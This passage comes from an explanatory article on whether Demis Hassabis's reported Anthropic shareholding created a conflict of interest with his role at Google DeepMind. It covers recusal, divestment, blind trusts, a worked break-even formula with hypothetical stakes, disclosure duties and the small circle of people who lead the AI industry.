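Recusal is similarly limited, because Hassabis could have stayed out of meetings about investing in Anthropic or about its chip contract but could not have avoided competing with Claude without giving up much of his job. Recusal has been easier since August, because Kavukcuoglu now runs Gemini, but Hassabis still advises him.

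Selling the shares removes the conflict completely but can be expensive. Ian Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his shares and missed out on at least $10 million, according to *Πούλησε τις μετοχές της Anthropic και έχασε τουλάχιστον 10 εκατ. δολάρια* (Kornaraki, 2026). Hogarth has chaired the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests the models of companies like Anthropic, so owning shares in one of them would have been an obvious conflict.

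Until November, Hassabis would have had to find a private buyer for his stake, and start-ups often restrict such sales. He could now sell on the stock market, although early shareholders commonly have to wait some months after a listing. Insider trading rules could also delay a sale. Alphabet forbids employees to trade on non-public information, and someone who knows how many chips Anthropic has ordered from Google may know more about Anthropic's plans than other investors do.

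In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages a person's assets without telling them what the trust buys or sells. If Hassabis put Anthropic shares into one, he would know at first that they were there. His incentive to help Anthropic would weaken only when he could no longer be sure the trust still held them, and the conflict would remain until the trustee sold them.

Google could reasonably have let Hassabis keep a small stake if he reported it and stayed out of decisions about investing in Anthropic or supplying it. If the stake made up much of his wealth, selling it would have been safer.

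### Is the stake harmless because Google owns Anthropic too?

One possible defence of Hassabis is that Google also profits when Anthropic does well, so his shares only give him another reason to want what his employer wants.

Suppose Hassabis owns a fraction *a* of Anthropic and a fraction *g* of Alphabet, and makes a decision that moves $1 of value from Google to Anthropic. His Anthropic shares gain *a* dollars. Alphabet loses the $1 but recovers 13.4 cents through its own stake, so it loses 86.6 cents overall. His part of that loss is 0.866 × *g*. He comes out ahead if:

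*a* > 0.866 × *g*

Using the 13.7% stake projected just before the listing, the factor would be 0.863.

The fractions of Alphabet and Anthropic that Hassabis owns are not public. Alphabet's proxy statement gives the shareholdings of its directors and named executive officers, and he is neither. The two examples below are invented, and in both he owns 0.01% of Alphabet, or about 1.2 million shares. The larger Anthropic stake is roughly what $1 million would have bought in the Series A, and the smaller is roughly what $34,000 would have bought.

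| | Larger Anthropic stake | Smaller Anthropic stake |
|---|---|---|
| His share of Anthropic, *a* | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| His share of Alphabet, *g* | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Gain on Anthropic shares if $1 billion moves | $300,000 | $10,000 |
| Loss on Alphabet shares | $86,600 | $86,600 |
| Net result for him | $213,400 gain | $76,600 loss |

He would profit from a decision that hurt Google only if he held the larger stake; he would lose money with the smaller one. Even with the larger stake, which would be worth more than $320 million, moving $1 billion out of Google would make him less than 0.1% richer. The formula leaves out the risk to his job and reputation.

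By the formula, if Google owned no part of Anthropic, Hassabis would profit from the transfer only if *a* were greater than *g*. Google's stake lowers that threshold slightly because it reduces the loss on his Alphabet shares. Favouring Anthropic therefore becomes less harmful to Google but a little more attractive to him.

Google's stake does bring their interests together when a favour is worth much more to Anthropic than it costs Google. Alphabet's break-even point is still about 7.5 times the cost, or $7.46 for each dollar. If a favour costs Google $1 and adds *x* dollars to Anthropic's value, Hassabis profits if:

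*a* × *x* + *g* × (0.134 × *x* − 1) > 0

| His stake in Anthropic | He profits if Anthropic gains more than | Alphabet profits if Anthropic gains more than |
|---|---|---|
| None | $7.46 | $7.46 |
| 0.001% | $4.27 | $7.46 |
| 0.03% | $0.32 | $7.46 |

If Hassabis owns no Anthropic shares, his financial interest matches Alphabet's exactly. With the larger stake, any favour that gives Anthropic between $0.32 and $7.46 for each dollar it costs Google would make him richer and Alphabet poorer. This range widens as his share of Anthropic grows.

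Google's holding reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. A favour from Hassabis to Anthropic would do Alphabet less harm because of the holding, and if the favour were valuable enough to Anthropic, both he and Alphabet would gain. But for less valuable favours, his personal shares can still give him a reason to act against his employer.

### Did the stake divide his loyalty, and should he have disclosed it?

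The second view is that Hassabis had divided loyalties and should have disclosed the stake. Jones came closest to saying this with the Sherwood News joke about "playing all sides". If Hassabis held shares while he ran Google DeepMind, he did have interests on both sides and a reason to favour Anthropic, but this doesn't show that he acted on it.

Under Google's current code, Hassabis clearly should have told the company about his stake in Anthropic, at least once Anthropic became both a partner and a competitor. He may well have done so.

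It is less clear that he owed the public the same information. The securities rules for executive officers probably didn't apply to him, and even if they had, they would not have required him to reveal a small stake. There are also good reasons not to make thousands of managers publish their private investments.

But Hassabis was not an ordinary manager. Alphabet's shares fell by about 5% on the day he stepped down, according to Nolan. Jeff Dean left the same day, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to Hassabis, but investors clearly cared who led Google's AI work. Many of them would probably have wanted to know that he had invested in one of Google's main competitors.

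Google could answer most of the remaining questions without revealing how much Hassabis invested. It could say whether and when he reported the stake, and which decisions he stayed out of. Anthropic hasn't clarified matters either, and did not respond when the financial news agency MT Newswires' *Market Chatter* (2026) asked for comment on the day the story appeared.

### A small circle of AI leaders

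Semafor focused more on how few people run the industry than on Hassabis's loyalty. It described a "new AI aristocracy" and pointed out that Suleyman, Hassabis's DeepMind co-founder, now leads Microsoft's AI business. Elon Musk and Sam Altman founded OpenAI together and later fought each other in court over it.

There is plenty of evidence for such a circle. The Financial Times listed Mistral, Harvey and Reflection AI among the companies started by former DeepMind employees. Schmidt, another early investor in Anthropic, still owns a third of a company that rents hangar space to Alphabet, and Google's co-founders, Brin and Larry Page, own the rest.

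These ties could affect who gets money, chips and jobs. They could also discourage criticism, because the company a researcher criticises may later invest in their own. But people who know each other can still compete hard. Musk and Altman went to court despite their shared history, and Anthropic hired Jumper away from Google even though Dario Amodei reportedly regards Hassabis as a role model.

Large companies' holdings probably matter more than any executive's private shares. Siegler (2026), in *Big Tech's Anthropic Bonanza • Jensen's Path Back*, found it "pretty nuts" that so few people were discussing how much of Anthropic big technology companies owned. Google's stake was worth $147 billion at the listing price, about 450 times the $323 million from the hypothetical $1 million investment.

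Conflict-of-interest rules are poorly suited to this wider concern because they cover one person and one employer at a time. Even if Hassabis sold any Anthropic shares he still has, Google would remain Anthropic's part-owner, supplier and competitor. American antitrust law bars anyone from being a director or officer of two large competing corporations at once, but it generally does not stop an executive of one from owning a small stake in the other.
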